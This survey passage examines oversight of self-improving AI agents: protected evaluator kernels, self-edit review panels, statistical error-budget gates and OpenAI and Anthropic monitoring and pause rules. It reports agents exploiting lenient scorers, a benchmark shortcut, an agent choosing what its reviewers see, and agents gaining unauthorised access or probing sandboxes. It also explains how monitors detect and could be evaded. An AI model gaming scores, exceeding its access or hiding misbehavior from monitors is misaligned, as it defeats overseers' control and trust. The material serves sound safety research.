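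### The Infinity Machine

The Infinity Machine is a research agent for problems whose answers a program or a data set can check. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) divides the system into a "genome", which the agent may edit, and a "kernel", which it may not. The genome holds the prompts, tools, stored advice and instructions for proposing further edits. The kernel holds the scorers, hidden data, gate, spending limits and version archive. Anything that would let the agent change its own grade goes in the kernel.

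The agents work in isolated sandboxes that contain neither kernel code nor hidden data. When an agent finishes, the kernel scores its solution in a separate sandbox and doesn't rely on the agent's account of what it ran. The agents see a public score, but if a task has hidden data, a private score determines which results count.

An edit to the genome has to pass four checks:

1. It may change at most 12 files, all of them in the genome. The kernel rejects any edit that alters a kernel file by even one byte.
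2. The kernel runs the old and new versions on two sets of small programming tasks, one of them held out. Neither score may fall by more than 0.03.
3. The new version may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run as the old one.
4. If the gain is larger than 0.3, the kernel parks the edit until a person has reviewed it.

The archive keeps every generation, so the operator can go back to any of them.

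The fourth check is unusual, because most gates make adoption easier as the gain grows. An exploited scorer would also produce a sudden jump, so it makes sense to have a person review one. The rule takes little of reviewers' time if real jumps of that size are rare. It doesn't catch small exploits, and it could not have been triggered yet. The scores run from 0 to 1, and the incumbent already had 0.927 on one set of tasks and 1.000 on the other, which left no room for a gain of 0.3.

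Ganesan ran the system on fourteen problems over six days in October 2026 and spent about $180 on the models. Four of its results, all in quantum information, improved on the best published ones. This is impressive for the price, but the unedited genome produced all four. The gate evaluated only one edit the system wrote for itself, which added four pieces of advice drawn from earlier runs. The edited version scored 0.944 against 0.927 on the first set of tasks and tied on the second, but it cost 2.02 times as much, so the gate rejected it. The gate worked as designed, but one rejection on cost is very little evidence of whether it would stop a harmful edit.

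Agents exploited lenient scorers four times, usually within a single iteration. Ganesan acknowledges that two of the verifiers were exploitable for a full iteration before anyone fixed them. Of the 39 runs that beat the solution they started from, eight owed some or all of their gain to a scorer that later needed correcting. As far as Ganesan could tell, no agent tried to read the hidden data or escape its sandbox, though nobody searched the records systematically for such attempts. The boundary therefore seems to have held, but agents still got scores they hadn't earned, because preventing a system from editing its evaluator doesn't fix the evaluator's existing flaws.

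In two of the four incidents, the agents had described the exploit in their own notes or final message before Ganesan found it in the scores. Reading those notes and messages is an extra check that takes little effort, but it works only as long as the agents keep writing down what they do.

### Ouroboros

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) gives its coding agent much more freedom, letting it edit the repository that holds its own source code, prompts, tools and review logic. A launcher and a supervisor outside that repository start and stop the agent. The owner chooses one of three modes: "light" blocks all edits to the repository, "advanced" allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the agent, and "pro" allows edits to those files too, subject to review.

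Before a core change takes effect, software runs fixed checks and takes a fingerprint of the exact edit. A panel of language models then reviews the edit and can block it. The software checks the fingerprint again before committing the change, so the agent can't alter an edit after the panel has seen it. If too few reviewers respond, the panel can't record a clean pass.

Model routing, the choice of which language model the agent calls, counts as an audited configuration change. Razzhigaev and colleagues point out that a different model can make the agent more capable, change what it refuses to do and multiply its costs, while the interface looks the same. The operator controls routing through a separate authenticated channel.

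If a new version crashes, the system can restore an earlier reviewed version without another review. The operator also has a stop command, /panic, which the supervisor reads before the agent handles any message. The supervisor then kills every process. The spending limit is also outside the agent, and the agent's ordinary tools can't raise it.

Razzhigaev and colleagues report strong benchmark results for Ouroboros, including 86.97% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 hard command-line tasks. They lowered this score to 86.74% after finding that one trial had passed by using an unintended shortcut. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, Ouroboros scored 58.2%, about level with the 59.4% scored by OpenAI's Codex using the same model. Self-editing was off in all of these tests, so the results show that Ouroboros is a capable agent but don't test its controls.

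The evidence on the controls comes from a real deployment of Hope, an Ouroboros agent that ran for 161 days up to 6 August 2026 and edited itself throughout. Hope made 1,085 self-modification commits, and the panel reviewed 1,522 attempted edits. In the recent part of the record, the panel blocked 63.5% of attempts. Hope did not resist a shutdown in any recorded episode. The high block rate could mean that the reviewers were careful or that the agent proposed a lot of bad edits. Nobody independently assessed the edits that passed, so the number of bad edits that got through is unknown. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that language-model reviewers can share the agent's blind spots.

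One of Hope's edits shows how much weaker this boundary is than the Infinity Machine's. Hope's reviews of its own code kept failing because the material was too long for the model to read. The agent found the cause and rewrote the code that selects material for these reviews so that it keeps the most central files. The repair was probably needed and went through the normal review, but it also meant that the agent decided which parts of its own code a reviewer would see.

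### When the evaluator has to change

The main objection to a protected layer is that evaluators go out of date. In The Infinity Machine's hardware task, agents had to redesign a chip component to use less energy, and the first two both reached the maximum score on their first run. Later agents had nothing to gain, and one returned its starting design unchanged. Ganesan then extended the scale, and the best design's energy use fell from 274.9 to 128.8 femtojoules per operation. The original design used 578.9, so without the change to the evaluator, the agents might have stopped at about two-thirds of the saving they eventually found.

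Evaluators also need repairs because agents learn to exploit them. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that this can't be avoided completely. Suppose that a gate always reaches a decision and that a candidate can predict the decision on itself. Someone could then build a candidate that performs worse than the incumbent if the gate accepts it and better if the gate rejects it, so either decision would be wrong. The theorem therefore rules out a gate that is both fully predictable and always right. The theorem doesn't establish how often real candidates would behave like this, and hidden test data makes the gate harder to predict.

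Some researchers therefore want evaluators to improve along with the agents. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the evaluator can change only between periods of search, called epochs. Coding agents developed this way beat a baseline on two benchmarks. The method also works on tasks such as writing papers, where no fixed benchmark can score the result directly. Chen and colleagues think the safety stakes are highest where a system changes its own evaluator with no person reviewing the result. Zhang and colleagues kept their evaluator fixed, but they consider this a limitation and would like to see it loosened in later versions.

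A changing evaluator still needs something fixed to check it against, so the protected layer gets smaller but doesn't disappear. *VeriEvolve* (2026) compares several of these systems, and each validates a new evaluator against an external benchmark, a formal proof checker, known correct answers or human judgement. The Red Queen system, for instance, tests proposed evaluators on held-out cases with known answers, so whoever controls those cases can control which evaluators pass.

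*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) outlines a procedure for comparing a new evaluator with the old one. Both judge the same frozen candidates, and people compare their decisions with a protected reference. Suppose the old evaluator accepts 30 of 100 candidates and the new one accepts 36, adding eight and dropping two. If independent results show that seven of the eight added candidates are improvements, the new evaluator is probably better, but if only one is, it is mostly just more lenient. The procedure is still a proposal, and the survey treats the wider problem as open.

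The two working systems differ in who may change the checks. In the Infinity Machine, the operator edits the kernel by hand. An evaluator written by an agent normally stays inactive until a person approves it. In autonomous mode, three automatic checks replace this approval. The kernel tests the evaluator on cases with known results, another agent tries to fool it, and after the search a third agent checks the winning solution without seeing the evaluator.

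Ganesan tried this mode three times. In one run, the second check caught an out-of-date record that would otherwise have led to a false claim of discovery. In another, the agent-written score was reversed, so a better solution would have scored lower. None of the checks detected this, because they tested whether the evaluator accepted valid solutions but not whether it ranked them correctly. No better solution turned up, so the mistake did no harm. Ganesan made the same mistake by hand on the hardware task and cancelled that run before any agent had started.

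The operator's own changes to the kernel don't go through any gate. Ganesan doesn't require a second reviewer or give a general rule for which earlier results to rescore after a repair. A repair can change scores a lot. When Ganesan tightened the scorer for a planet search, the score for the same list of claims fell from 94.5 points to 30.5. The checks are also less separate from the system than they appear, because Claude helped write the kernel and the verifiers, and the agents they constrain also run on Claude models.

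In Ouroboros, the owner decides whether the agent may edit its governing files. If the owner chooses "pro", the existing panel reviews the edits, and a change to the limits of review also needs a review of the plan behind it. Razzhigaev and colleagues don't specify a set of known good and bad edits that a changed panel would have to judge correctly. Without such a set, a panel with a blind spot could approve a new review procedure with the same blind spot.

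## The case for a fixed lifetime error budget

Even an evaluator that nobody can tamper with makes mistakes, because scores are noisy. If a gate has a 5% chance of accepting any change that isn't a real improvement, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance among $n$ such changes is $1 - 0.95^n$. This passes one half at 14 changes and reaches 64% at 20 and 99.4% at 100.

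People who favour an error budget would set a limit on the total risk of a false acceptance before the first change, say 5%, and give each decision a share of it. The limit covers the whole series, however many changes the agent proposes and whatever part of the pipeline they affect, so nobody has to judge how risky a particular edit looks. This approach still needs a protected layer around the evaluator and the budget records.

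### Proof before every change

The strictest gate would accept only changes that someone has proved to be improvements. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical program that works this way. The Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, can rewrite any of its own code. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for mathematical proofs. It also has a list of axioms, which describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and its utility function (the measure of success that it has to maximise). It carries out a rewrite only after finding a proof that

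$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep the current code}).$$

If the machine keeps its current code, it continues to search for better rewrites. The proof therefore has to show that switching now is better than waiting for an alternative, not just that the new code is better than the old. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal in this sense if the axioms are consistent.

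Some of these proofs could be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to install, the machine can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating its exact utility. The machine can even replace its own proof searcher, as long as the old searcher first proves that the replacement is worthwhile. This design is more permissive than one with a protected layer, since almost none of the software is permanently off limits.

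But a machine that waits for proof misses many improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would have to ignore some good rewrites. A real machine would also miss those it couldn't prove were good in the time available. Requiring proof would rule out almost every change to a training pipeline. An engineer has to try cutting a learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ and look at the scores to find out whether it makes a particular model more accurate, because nobody can derive that from axioms.

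### Bio-creep in medical software

The statisticians Feng, Emerson and Simon studied repeated approval in medicine in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019, published in *Biometrics* in 2021). They considered diagnostic software that a manufacturer keeps updating under rules agreed in advance, as the FDA had proposed in 2019. They allowed the manufacturer to propose any update, including harmful ones, and asked which approval rules would keep the software from getting worse.

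The concern was bio-creep, a term from drug trials. A non-inferiority trial aims to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug only has to come close to the last one approved, small losses can add up to a large one, even though every drug passed its trial.

Feng and colleagues simulated this with software that started with a sensitivity of 78.8% (the share of sick patients it flags) and a specificity of 78.7% (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update passed if neither measure fell by more than five points and at least one improved. The simulated manufacturer made each update 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Each pair of updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When the gate compared each update only with the latest approved version, it approved about nine updates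 over 200 periods, and sensitivity fell to 71.5% and specificity to 71.9%.

One of their alternative policies requires each update to pass a test against every version approved so far, and the tests share an error budget. In the same simulation, the budget limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 over a moving window of 15 periods. Each test used part of the budget when it started, and the policy restored that part once the test left the window. Sensitivity ended at 77.8% and specificity at 78.1%, with no bad approvals.

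If the window has no end, spent budget is never restored, and the budget covers the software's whole life. The lifetime budgets that people now propose for AI systems derive directly from this idea. Feng and colleagues already saw that changes get harder to approve as such a budget runs down.

The protection also delayed good updates. When every proposal raised both measures by four points, all the updating policies ended at about 80% sensitivity. Average sensitivity over the run, however, was 75.3% with the budget, 77.1% when the gate used only the latest version, and 79.0% when it approved everything.

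The guarantee also assumes that the patients stay much the same. In a simulation where the better version kept changing, the software averaged 68.7% sensitivity under the budgeted policy and 71.2% with no updates. The follow-up *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) makes the same point about earlier online testing methods, which control the error rate only if all the data come independently from one unchanging distribution. An AI system whose users keep bringing new kinds of task doesn't meet that condition.

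### How the Statistical Gödel Machine decides

Wu and colleagues published the Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) in October 2025 and revised it in 2026. It keeps the Gödel machine's rule that every change must be justified, but accepts statistical evidence instead of proof. A candidate has to be strictly better than the incumbent, so SGM doesn't allow the small losses that lead to bio-creep. Wu and colleagues credit Feng, Emerson and Simon with the earlier idea of approving persistent updates statistically, and don't claim to introduce new statistics. Their guarantee is much weaker than Schmidhuber's because it covers one declared score, not everything the system might do later.

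Edit (a), the lower learning rate, would go through SGM like this:

1. The agent trains a branch with the lower rate and looks at its score on development data. It can discard weak ideas here without using any of the budget.
2. The system freezes the candidate and the incumbent. It also fixes the score, the way it will sample problems and the statistical test.
3. The system numbers the attempt and reserves its share of the budget before anyone sees a result. If the attempt crashes, it still counts.
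4. Both versions answer the same freshly drawn problems. Each problem gives +1 if only the candidate is right, −1 if only the incumbent is right, and 0 otherwise.
5. If the evidence passes the test, the candidate becomes the incumbent. Otherwise the incumbent stays. The system records the outcome, and the share is gone either way.

Screening and confirmation should use different problems. An agent that tries thirty learning rates and picks the one with the highest score will usually pick one that was partly lucky, and that luck doesn't carry over to fresh problems. The agent also can't ask for a few more problems after narrowly failing confirmation, unless the test allows for this from the start.

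One test that does allow it works like a series of bets. The system starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of its current wealth that the candidate will win the next comparison. After $n$ problems, the wealth is

$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 + \lambda X_i),$$

where $X_i$ is the result on problem $i$. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, these bets don't make money on average, and a theorem called Ville's inequality says that the chance of ever reaching a wealth of $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The gate accepts the candidate if the wealth gets that high. With a share of 0.025, it has to reach 40. People can check the running total as often as they like without raising the error rate, so statisticians call such tests anytime-valid.

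The evidence applies only to what the system froze. If it froze a checkpoint and tested it on new problems, a pass shows that this checkpoint is better than the old one, but not that lowering the learning rate is good policy for later runs. To establish that, the system would have to train many pairs of models, one at the old rate and one at the new, and treat each pair as one observation, which would take far more compute.

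### Why the total stays within the limit

Let $\delta$ be the whole budget and $\alpha_k$ the share reserved for attempt $k$. Write $H_k$ for the event that candidate $k$ is no better than the incumbent, and $A_k$ for the event that the gate accepts it. A false acceptance is then $H_k \cap A_k$, meaning that both happen. The proof takes four steps:

1. The system freezes both versions before drawing any evidence. $H_k$ is therefore already true or false at that point, although nobody knows which.
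2. If the candidate really is better, accepting it isn't an error, so the attempt adds nothing to the risk.
3. If it isn't better, the test accepts it with probability at most $\alpha_k$, whatever happened in earlier attempts. This gives $P(H_k \cap A_k) \le \alpha_k$.
4. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

Therefore

$$P(\text{any false acceptance}) \le \sum_k \alpha_k \le \delta.$$

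The fourth step holds even when the attempts are not independent, which matters because an agent learns from its rejections and builds each candidate on earlier results. The proof requires only that the evidence at each attempt be fresh and that the test be valid for that evidence, so it holds even if the agent is dishonest or incompetent.

If people know the number of attempts in advance, they can divide the budget equally. With ten attempts and a total of 0.05, each gets 0.005. For an open-ended series, the shares have to shrink quickly enough for their sum to stay finite. Wu and colleagues use

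$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}\right).$$

When these shares are added up, the middle terms cancel, and the total after $K$ attempts is $\delta\left(1 - \frac{1}{K+1}\right)$, which never reaches $\delta$.

If the definition of the score stays the same and every change goes through the gate, the incumbent's true score never falls, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. It may never rise either, because a gate that rejected every change would also satisfy the bound. The guarantee doesn't cover edits to the evaluator itself, such as edit (d), because passing under the old score doesn't establish anything about the new one.

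### How much evidence a share requires

A smaller share means a stricter test, so later candidates need more evidence. For a simple test with a fixed sample, Wu and colleagues show that the following number of paired problems is enough to accept a candidate with true gain $\mu$ with probability at least $1 - \beta$:

$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

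Suppose that the candidate really is five percentage points better ($\mu = 0.05$) and the team wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of accepting it ($\beta = 0.2$). With a total budget of 0.05, the formula gives:

| Attempt | Share of the budget | Spent so far | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 8,100 |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 0.0333 | 9,600 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0455 | 13,100 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 0.0495 | 18,200 |

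The hundredth attempt gets a share of the error budget about 5,000 times smaller than the first, but needs only slightly more than twice as many pairs. This is probably the best practical argument for a lifetime budget. A gate that allowed a 5% error on every attempt would need about 7,200 pairs each time, so the lifetime limit requires 13% more pairs for the first attempt and about 80% more for the tenth.

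The size of the gain matters much more. Because $\mu$ is squared, a one-point gain needs 25 times as many pairs as a five-point gain, or about 200,000 at the first attempt. AutoRL's monitoring set had 190 problems. With 190 pairs, the formula would guarantee 80% power at the first attempt only for a gain of about 33 points.

This formula is conservative. A test designed for right-or-wrong answers can work with far fewer examples when the two versions usually agree, but many pipelines would still need far larger test sets than they have now.

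### What SGM's experiments found

The main simulation used a program that estimates the area under a curve by dividing it into strips. The system could change only the number of strips, from 8 to 64, and the score was the share of 36 test problems on which the error was at most 0.001. Wu and colleagues ran each gate 2,000 times, for 40 rounds each time. Because they had worked out every answer beforehand, they knew which changes were improvements.

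The screening gate adopted any candidate that did better on eight randomly drawn problems. The other two gates used the same screening, followed by a fresh confirmation test. One allowed a 5% error at every test, while the other, SGM, divided a total of 5% across the whole run.

| Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Final success rate | Pairs evaluated per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
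| Confirmation at 5% each time | None observed | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| SGM | None observed | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | None observed | 47.22% | 0 |

SGM had no false acceptances in 2,000 runs, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.2%, but it used about 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening alone. Every run with a false acceptance under screening included a change that made the program worse. These mistakes still lowered final success by less than two points, so many of them must have been small or short-lived.

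Confirmation at 5% each time did just as well with slightly less work. This experiment is good evidence for testing candidates on fresh data, but it doesn't show any benefit from a lifetime limit. With a stricter accuracy requirement, even screening alone made no false acceptances. All three gates then ended at 60.96%, so SGM's extra evaluations didn't improve the result.

A second set of simulations did show a difference between the two confirmation gates. The gate that allowed a 5% chance of error at each test falsely accepted a change in 3.35% to 3.95% of runs, depending on the setting, while SGM did so in 0.15% to 0.20%. But at least 98.7% of that reduction came from runs in which the falsely accepted change had no effect, and SGM also accepted fewer real improvements.

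Even without a lifetime limit, fewer than 4% of the 40-round runs had any false acceptance. The opening calculation gave a 64% chance of at least one false acceptance after 20 bad changes because it assumed that every test errs at its permitted rate of 5%. The tests in these runs evidently stayed well below that rate, and a real gate may also do much better than the calculation suggests. The case for a lifetime budget is that it limits the overall chance of a false acceptance even if every test errs as often as it is allowed to.

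Wu and colleagues also tried SGM on a real training run, with the same kind of change as edit (a). They trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on photographs in 100 categories for 90 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.1. From that checkpoint, they trained three branches for another 20 passes each, at rates of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01. The branch at 0.01 did best on the development images and went to confirmation. On 25,000 fresh draws from a reserved pool of images, the branch was right and the old model wrong 3,941 times, while the old model was right and the branch wrong 954 times. SGM accepted the branch, which had gained 11.9 percentage points in accuracy, at the 0.025 level.

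The next three branches started from the adopted model, with rates of 0.01, 0.003 and 0.001. The best of them gained 0.43 points on the development images. On the confirmation images where only one of the two models was right, it was the new one 401 times and the adopted one 405 times, so SGM kept the adopted model. SGM hadn't shown that the new model was harmful, but rejecting it gave up almost no improvement, since it was only 0.04 points better on a separate audit set.

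The second attempt also shows how much a suitable test can reduce the gain needed to pass. The two models disagreed on only 806 of the 25,000 draws, and SGM used an exact test based on those disagreements. The candidate needed to win about 440 of them, a gain of roughly 0.3 points. The simpler test behind the sample-size formula would have required a measured gain of about two points.

Each confirmation test in this run took only about 32 seconds of computation, compared with just over four hours for the training. Testing would take much longer relative to training for a coding agent that needs many minutes to attempt each task.

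This run can't show that a lifetime budget is necessary, since a 5% limit at each test would have led to the same two decisions. SGM also compared the new checkpoint with its parent, so the first gain combined the effect of the lower learning rate with the benefit of training for longer. On the audit images, the branch that kept the old rate improved from 65.4% to 68.8%, and the branch with the lower rate reached 77.4%, so about 8.6 of the 12 points came from the lower rate.

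The revised paper withdraws some of its earlier evidence. The original experiments included a series of 40 proposals on the same kind of image task, with adoptions at rounds 6 and 21. Wu and colleagues now treat this series as exploratory. They recalculated the lower limit for the gain at round 21 under several plausible assumptions, and it was always below zero, so the evidence wouldn't have justified adoption. They also no longer count positive results on CIFAR-10 (a set of small images) and LunarLander (a simulated landing task) as certified improvements. On CIFAR-100, the gain was 1.5 points in a matched comparison, while an earlier figure of 5.5 used a different baseline. This leaves one certified change to a trained model.

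### When the evaluator is too generous

SGM's budget covers bad luck in sampling, but not an evaluator that consistently scores the candidate too high. For example, a language-model judge might give longer answers higher scores, and an edit might make answers longer without making them more correct. Testing on more problems doesn't help, because it only makes the biased score more precise. The Atari programs that lost every point but did well on their own tests are an extreme case.

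Lonkar's correction measures the exaggeration and subtracts it. It needs a more trustworthy way of scoring, such as a program that checks answers or a panel of people who don't know which version they are judging. This is the reference procedure. For each candidate, the everyday evaluator scores both versions on one fresh sample. On a second fresh sample, the evaluator and the reference procedure both score both versions, and the difference between the gains they report is the evaluator's bias. The corrected lower limit for the gain is

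$$L = \left(\bar d - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/e)}{n}}\right) - \left(\bar w + \sqrt{\frac{8\ln(1/c)}{m}}\right).$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average gain measured by the everyday evaluator over $n$ problems, and $\bar w$ is the average bias over $m$ problems. The square roots allow for sampling error, and $e$ and $c$ are the shares of the error budget for the two samples. The gate subtracts a pessimistic estimate of the bias from a pessimistic estimate of the gain. The shares are inversely proportional to the square of the candidate's number, so the total over all candidates stays within the budget.

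Lonkar wants a new calibration sample for every candidate, because an edit can change the style of the answers and therefore how the evaluator judges them. A bias estimate from an earlier version may be wrong for the current one.

He tested the correction in a simulation with 3,000 campaigns of ten candidates each. On average, half the candidates were good, with a true gain of 0.25, and half were harmful, with a true loss of 0.10. A candidate needed a gain of at least 0.05 to pass. When the evaluator added 0.25 to every candidate's gain, a harmful one appeared to gain 0.15, enough to pass. Without calibration, the gate accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. The other three probably contained no harmful candidates, since about one campaign in 1,024 would have only good ones. With calibration, the gate accepted no harmful candidates.

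The result depends heavily on the size of the bias. At a bias of 0.10, a harmful candidate appeared to have no effect, and the gate made no mistakes even without calibration. Calibration also made the gate miss good candidates when data were limited. At a bias of 0.25, the calibrated gate accepted 65.7% of good candidates with 5,000 problems in each sample and all of them with 20,000.

In another test, Lonkar deliberately used an unrepresentative calibration sample, in which the bias was 0.05 instead of 0.25. The gate then accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 campaigns. The correction works only if the calibration problems resemble the ones used for the gate's decision, and the formula provides no way to check this.

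The method also needs many observations. For three measures and a margin of 0.10 above the required gain, Lonkar's cautious calculation gives 84,564 observations per measure for the first candidate and 158,247 for the tenth. For the first candidate, 67,651 of these need the reference procedure. People scoring one pair of answers a minute would need more than 1,100 hours to do that. The method therefore seems practical only where a program can do the trusted scoring. Nobody has yet tested it on a real agent.

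### How tolerated losses add up

SGM uses a single score, but most systems have other abilities that they shouldn't lose as that score rises. For example, a model might get better at mathematics but worse at following instructions. Requiring every change to improve every ability would be too strict, so Lonkar allows a small loss in each protected ability. This tolerance makes bio-creep possible again.

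He protects these abilities by comparing each candidate with a fixed reference version rather than with the incumbent. Suppose the tolerance is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. If each change could lose 0.02 compared with the one before, twenty changes could lose 0.40. If every candidate has to stay within 0.02 of the same reference, the total loss can't exceed 0.02 after any number of changes, as long as the test results are accurate.

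A reference can become obsolete, though, and then someone will want to replace it. Lonkar requires a "bridge test" between the old and new references, with its own tolerance $\rho$ and its own share of the same error budget. If $Q$ is the score on a protected ability, $A^{(0)}$ the original reference and $A$ the current version after $K$ replacements, then

$$Q(A) - Q(A^{(0)}) \ge -\left(\epsilon + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\rho_k\right),$$

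where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance against the latest reference. The proof adds up the permitted loss at each step from the original reference to the current version. With $\epsilon = 0.02$ and five replacements at 0.01 each, the permitted fall is $0.02 + 5 \times 0.01 = 0.07$. A model that began by completing 80% of some protected set of tasks could end at 73% without failing a single test.

The loss may not happen, but the organisation now has a number to approve or reject before it starts replacing references. If it set $\rho$ to zero, it would have to show by measurement that every new reference does at least as well on each protected ability, which is hard when a change leaves most abilities almost the same. The losses add up in this way only if the measure and the tasks stay the same throughout. If the organisation changes its test at the third replacement, it can no longer compare the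 current version with the original by adding the numbers.

### Certificates for every decision

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, July 2026) puts a version of SGM's gate into a larger design for agents. The underlying language model stays frozen, but the agent can change its harness and a small component that chooses among written strategy instructions. After each round, the system writes a certificate, a structured record of the decision, the error budget it used and the measurements behind it. An auditor can later see whether each change passed and how much of the budget it used.

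The gate also tries to allow for the way an edit changes the agent's own data. An agent that gets faster at small repairs may start to receive more small repairs, so its earlier test tasks no longer represent its work. If $L$ is the lower limit for the gain on paired tasks, Sengupta admits an edit only when

$$L - \varepsilon W_1 \ge -\tau.$$

$W_1$ measures how far apart the rewards of the old and new versions are, $\varepsilon$ estimates how strongly a change in the agent shifts its future data, and $\tau$ is a tolerance. For example, with $L = 0.03$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $W_1 = 0.04$ and no tolerance, the corrected gain is $0.03 - 0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.01$, so the edit passes. If $\varepsilon$ were 1, the corrected gain would be $-0.01$ and the edit would fail. When the evidence isn't good enough, the gate returns "no solution found" and keeps the incumbent, possibly forever. A tolerance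 above zero would allow slightly harmful edits, and because each edit is compared with the latest version, the harm could accumulate, as in bio-creep.

The individual statistical methods come from published work, but Sengupta states that nobody has proved the combination safe when the agent generates the proposals and each edit shifts the data. The correction also needs a reliable upper limit for $\varepsilon$, and it is unclear how an operator would get one. In live tests on 52 software repair tasks, the wider system raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. Those tests left out the gate for harness edits because it took too long to run.

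## The case for watching whole training runs and stopping them

Testing every edit is slow. In most of the controls they published in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic instead grade the model and the work it is doing, watch how it behaves throughout, and halt the work if something looks wrong. Neither company presents this as a general theory of how to control automated changes, but it is implicit in what they do.

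The two approaches can treat the same edit differently. Under a tier scheme, edit (a), the lower learning rate, is low-tier in any run that has a saved checkpoint. Under the developers' approach, supervision depends more on which model is being trained and what that model can reach. A small mathematics model with no tools might need little supervision even if an agent reweights its reward. If a model might be able to break into computer systems, monitors watch the whole run, including the parts nobody has edited.

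Watching the whole run can also reveal harm that builds up over several edits. Suppose five successive changes to a data filter each remove 4% of the remaining chemistry problems. Each is below the 5% warning level in the table of example edits, but together they remove about 18%.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a period of limited internal use in which a model trained to work on long tasks failed in ways that the company's existing evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access and similarly concluded that a monitor should check what a sequence of actions is working towards, as well as whether each action is allowed. It then built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences and restored limited access.

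### OpenAI's rules of August 2026

Both companies tightened their controls after their AI agents gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems several times during tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) sets out the new rules.

OpenAI applies its strictest security safeguards to workloads that involve Astra, its cyber models or any other cyber-related work. A workload is any training job, evaluation or other task on the company's research computers. Astra was then unreleased, and on 7 August OpenAI had determined that it might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

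Monitoring covers more than that. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol, one of the company's existing models. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools, even outside training and evaluation. An alert moves through the system like this:

1. Activation classifiers, which are detectors that read the model's internal activity, check every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produces.
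2. If they find something, they pass it to a series of automated investigators, each using more computation than the last. These examine the model's tool actions, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing the activity.
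4. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. If those teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The default in the last step matters because without it, people could spend hours discussing an unclear alert while the run continued. But OpenAI says only that responders are "expected" to pause, which leaves them some discretion. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* uses the stronger word "required". The two 30-minute limits are also separate, so a run could continue for an hour after the monitors first detected a problem without missing either target. Neither limit includes the time before detection.

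OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. Inference is the work of producing the model's answers. If inference took 60% of a training run's compute, monitoring would add about 12% to the run's total.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments and attacked them to look for weaknesses. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the model's behaviour and the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many Astra and cyber workloads were also still paused. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI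 development over safety concerns.

### Anthropic's paused environments

Anthropic divided its training more finely, by environment. In reinforcement learning, an environment is a set of tasks with their tools and grader, and one run can use many environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company paused higher-risk environments for pre-release models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says the company did this to gain time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden the sandboxes.

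For its evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its testing environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic then adapted the classifier for training so that it wouldn't give the model an incentive to evade detection. A model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it could learn to hide its misbehavior instead of stopping.

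Earlier, in April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month and rebuilt the review process. It had been producing new environments faster than its systems could vet them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could exploit, and returned them to use only once they were fixed.

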